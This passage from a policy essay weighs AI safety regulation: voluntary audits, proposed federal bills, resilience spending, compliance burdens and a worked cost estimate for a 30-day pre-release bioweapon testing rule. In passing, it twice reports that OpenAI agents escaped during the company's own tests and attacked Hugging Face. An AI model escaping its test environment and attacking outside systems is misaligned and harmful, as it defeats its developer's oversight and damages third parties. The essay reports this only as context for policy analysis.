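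The accord could fail without the public noticing, because companies will set the standards that their auditors apply, and an auditor who finds a fault may have no right to publish it. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for government standards and compulsory independent audits. A year of audits should provide some evidence about who was right. If outsiders keep discovering serious incidents that no auditor reported, and no company delays a release because of an audit, self-policing has not worked.

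### Light federal rules

Supporters of light-touch federal rules usually want Congress to ask developers for some disclosure and to override stricter state laws. They claim that well-designed policy avoids the tradeoff, because one simple national rule would protect the public without holding companies back.

Proposals in Congress vary in how strictly they would regulate AI. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would require independent safety audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and would override state laws on model development for three years (Semafor, *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*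 (Stan, 2026). That draft would also override state laws.

Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That week Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

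In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS found that the strongest state AI bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. These modest laws, such as California's SB 53, are easy to obey but may change little.

Researchers could test a light rule before Congress passes it by checking whether the proposed disclosures would have warned anyone of past failures. The few facts that a16z wants developers to disclose would have given no warning that OpenAI's agents might escape. Audits and incident reports would have been more likely to provide one. Supporters of a light rule also predict that overriding state laws will let companies move faster. If developers' release dates and legal budgets stay the same afterwards, state laws were not slowing them down.

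### Safety that leaves room for experiment

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, suggests sorting these policies differently, by whether they favour "dynamism" or "stasis". She takes the terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel prefers dynamism, a world of constant creation and competition, to stasis, in which planners seek stability and control.

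Toner thinks some popular safety ideas lean towards stasis, including keeping the number of leading AI projects small, restricting dangerous technology to a few people, and requiring a licence to train frontier models. She co-organised workshops on licensing in August 2023, and the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least then. But she thinks advanced AI could itself destroy dynamism, either through a catastrophe or by letting a few people take power and keep it. A safety policy that prevented the catastrophe by concentrating power would still fail by her standard.

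She doesn't claim to have a full solution, but several policies fit her aim. Transparency and whistleblower protections let people act on better information and criticise those in charge. Outside audits make a company's promises more credible. Open models let many people experiment, though she would add some precautions before anyone openly releases a frontier model.

By her distinction, Amodei's plan partly supports dynamism and partly conflicts with it. Published risk reports and audits give outsiders more information to use, while a power to block releases makes new models depend on official approval. Limiting that power to four risks and allowing appeals to a court would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

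The measures Toner likes also have a weakness, because publishing a danger doesn't stop anyone from releasing the model. If developers repeatedly ignored clear warnings from outsiders, that would be strong evidence that transparency is not enough. Her worry about stasis would look justified if a power to block releases left only two or three companies able to release frontier models.

### Shifting the frontier

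Some policies try to shift the possibility frontier outward. Technology-forcing standards can do this, but they need a measurable target. Governments can also pay for protective technologies directly, which Toner calls "differential technological development". Bryan and Teodoridis note that market incentives, as well as regulation, steer technology. But markets alone may supply too little protection. For example, a building's owner pays for better ventilation, while much of the benefit goes to visitors and the people they would have infected.

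The essay *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call* points out that most of the harms people fear from AI already exist in some form, and so do partial remedies. Cleaner indoor air, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and sewage monitoring would help against both flu and an engineered virus. Stricter checks at mobile phone companies would stop some criminals from taking over a victim's number, whether or not the criminals use AI.

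Suppose better ventilation costs $10 billion a year and prevents $8 billion of harm from ordinary illness. The programme then breaks even if it also reduces the expected damage from an engineered pandemic by $2 billion a year. If such a pandemic would do $5 trillion of damage, lowering its yearly chance by 0.04 percentage points would be enough. If the programme instead prevents $12 billion of harm from ordinary illness, it is worth funding even if AI never helps anyone make a virus. People who disagree about AI risk can then support it for different reasons.

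Anthropic's framework lists many such measures. Companies that make DNA to order would screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers and replace old software in power and water systems. They would also prepare to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as today, each within a week, because AI is finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

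Many of these measures take years to build, and some protective tools, such as models that find security flaws, can also help attackers. Anthropic admits it has much less to suggest against loss of control. A developer could also cite public spending on resilience as a reason to do less itself.

Governments can check whether defenses are improving without waiting for an attack. They could improve the air in a randomly chosen half of a group of schools and compare sick days between the two halves. They could also send test reports of flaws and time the repairs.

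### Who pays

One objection to the phrase "false choice" is that it hides who pays. A policy can benefit society as a whole while harming particular people. Suppose a testing rule is worth $100 million a year to the public. Five large developers pay $2 million each to comply, and 500 small ones pay $100,000 each. Society gains a net $40 million, but the small developers pay five-sixths of the $60 million cost.

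A defender of the rule can reply that who bears the compliance costs depends on how the rule is designed. If the large developers' models account for 90% of the benefit, exempting the small firms raises the net gain to $80 million, because the rule then yields $90 million of benefit at a cost of $10 million. The defender can add that having no rule also harms people. Herbosch calls inaction an active choice that weakens existing protections, and estimates of compliance costs leave out the losses of the people who had those protections.

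Faster progress also leaves some people worse off. Amodei thinks AI may cause lasting job losses and proposes wage insurance, which would compensate people who have to take a lower-paid job. The draft by Trahan and Obernolte would require companies to report when AI is a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. These reports would help to show whom progress harms, as compliance figures help to show who pays for safety.

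These replies answer the objection only if supporters of a policy say whom it will burden, which they can avoid doing by calling the trade-off a "false choice."

### Rules that suit the largest companies

Critics also say that established companies welcome rules because their rivals can't afford to comply. When Amodei published his June proposal, the Axios article *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

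The revenue and spending thresholds Anthropic proposes would exempt start-ups, but not every challenger. Among the companies covered, fixed compliance costs would most burden one that had just passed a threshold, as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. Much of that disadvantage would disappear if developers paid into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund paid the evaluators. Anthropic already suggests pooled funding as a way to keep evaluators independent.

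Weak rules can also suit large companies. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* warns that Europe's proposal to loosen its digital rules could legalise large data collections that companies gathered unlawfully. Dominant firms would then keep their advantage, and European rivals would find it harder to catch up. Under the White House accord, six large companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could choose standards they already satisfy.

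It is more useful to ask what a rule costs per dollar of revenue at firms of different sizes, and what the largest firms would have to change, than to ask which companies support it.

### Judging a rule on testing before release

Suppose Congress considers this rule. Before a frontier developer releases a model that is clearly more capable than its last, an independent evaluator must test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials then have 30 days to block the release. The six questions for judging a claim about tradeoffs also apply to this rule.

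For this rule, safety means a lower chance that a released model contributes to a biological attack, and progress means earlier use of better models. What the rule covers depends on how it defines release. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Under that definition, the rule would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped during the company's own tests. Preventing such escapes should therefore not count as a benefit of the rule.

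Developers would pay for the tests, and their customers would wait while the tests were run. The burden might be greatest for developers of open-weight models, because they can't rely on filters to pass.

Frontier developers already test their own models. In May 2026 the American government also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The rule would make testing compulsory and add an official decision and a waiting period. Its benefits and drawbacks are therefore both smaller than they would be if no testing took place now.

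Nobody has measured the cost of a 30-day wait before an AI model's release. Studies of drugs and medical devices suggest that requiring approval before sale can be expensive, but those reviews usually take much longer than 30 days. If engineers keep working on the next model during the wait, users stay a month behind where they would have been, but the lag doesn't grow. Suppose each new model is worth $10 million a day more to users than the one it replaces, and developers release four a year. The wait then costs 30 × $10 million × 4 = $1.2 billion a year.

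Evaluators could start on a nearly finished version while the developer prepares the release. If that cut the wait to 15 days, the cost would halve to $600 million. Allowing a release to go ahead when officials miss their deadline would prevent long delays, but it could let through a model that nobody had properly examined.

If a biological attack would cost $1 trillion, the 15-day version has to lower the yearly chance of one by at least 0.06 percentage points to justify its cost. If that chance is 1% without the rule, the tests must remove 6% of the risk. If it is 0.05%, even perfect tests would cost more than they save.

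Nobody knows the true chance, but officials can measure how many dangerous models the evaluators catch. They would also have to account for attackers who switch to another model. Open models soon catch up with today's closed ones, so a rule that foreign open-weight developers ignored would mostly delay the danger. The value of that delay depends on whether governments use it to prepare defences such as vaccines and cleaner air.
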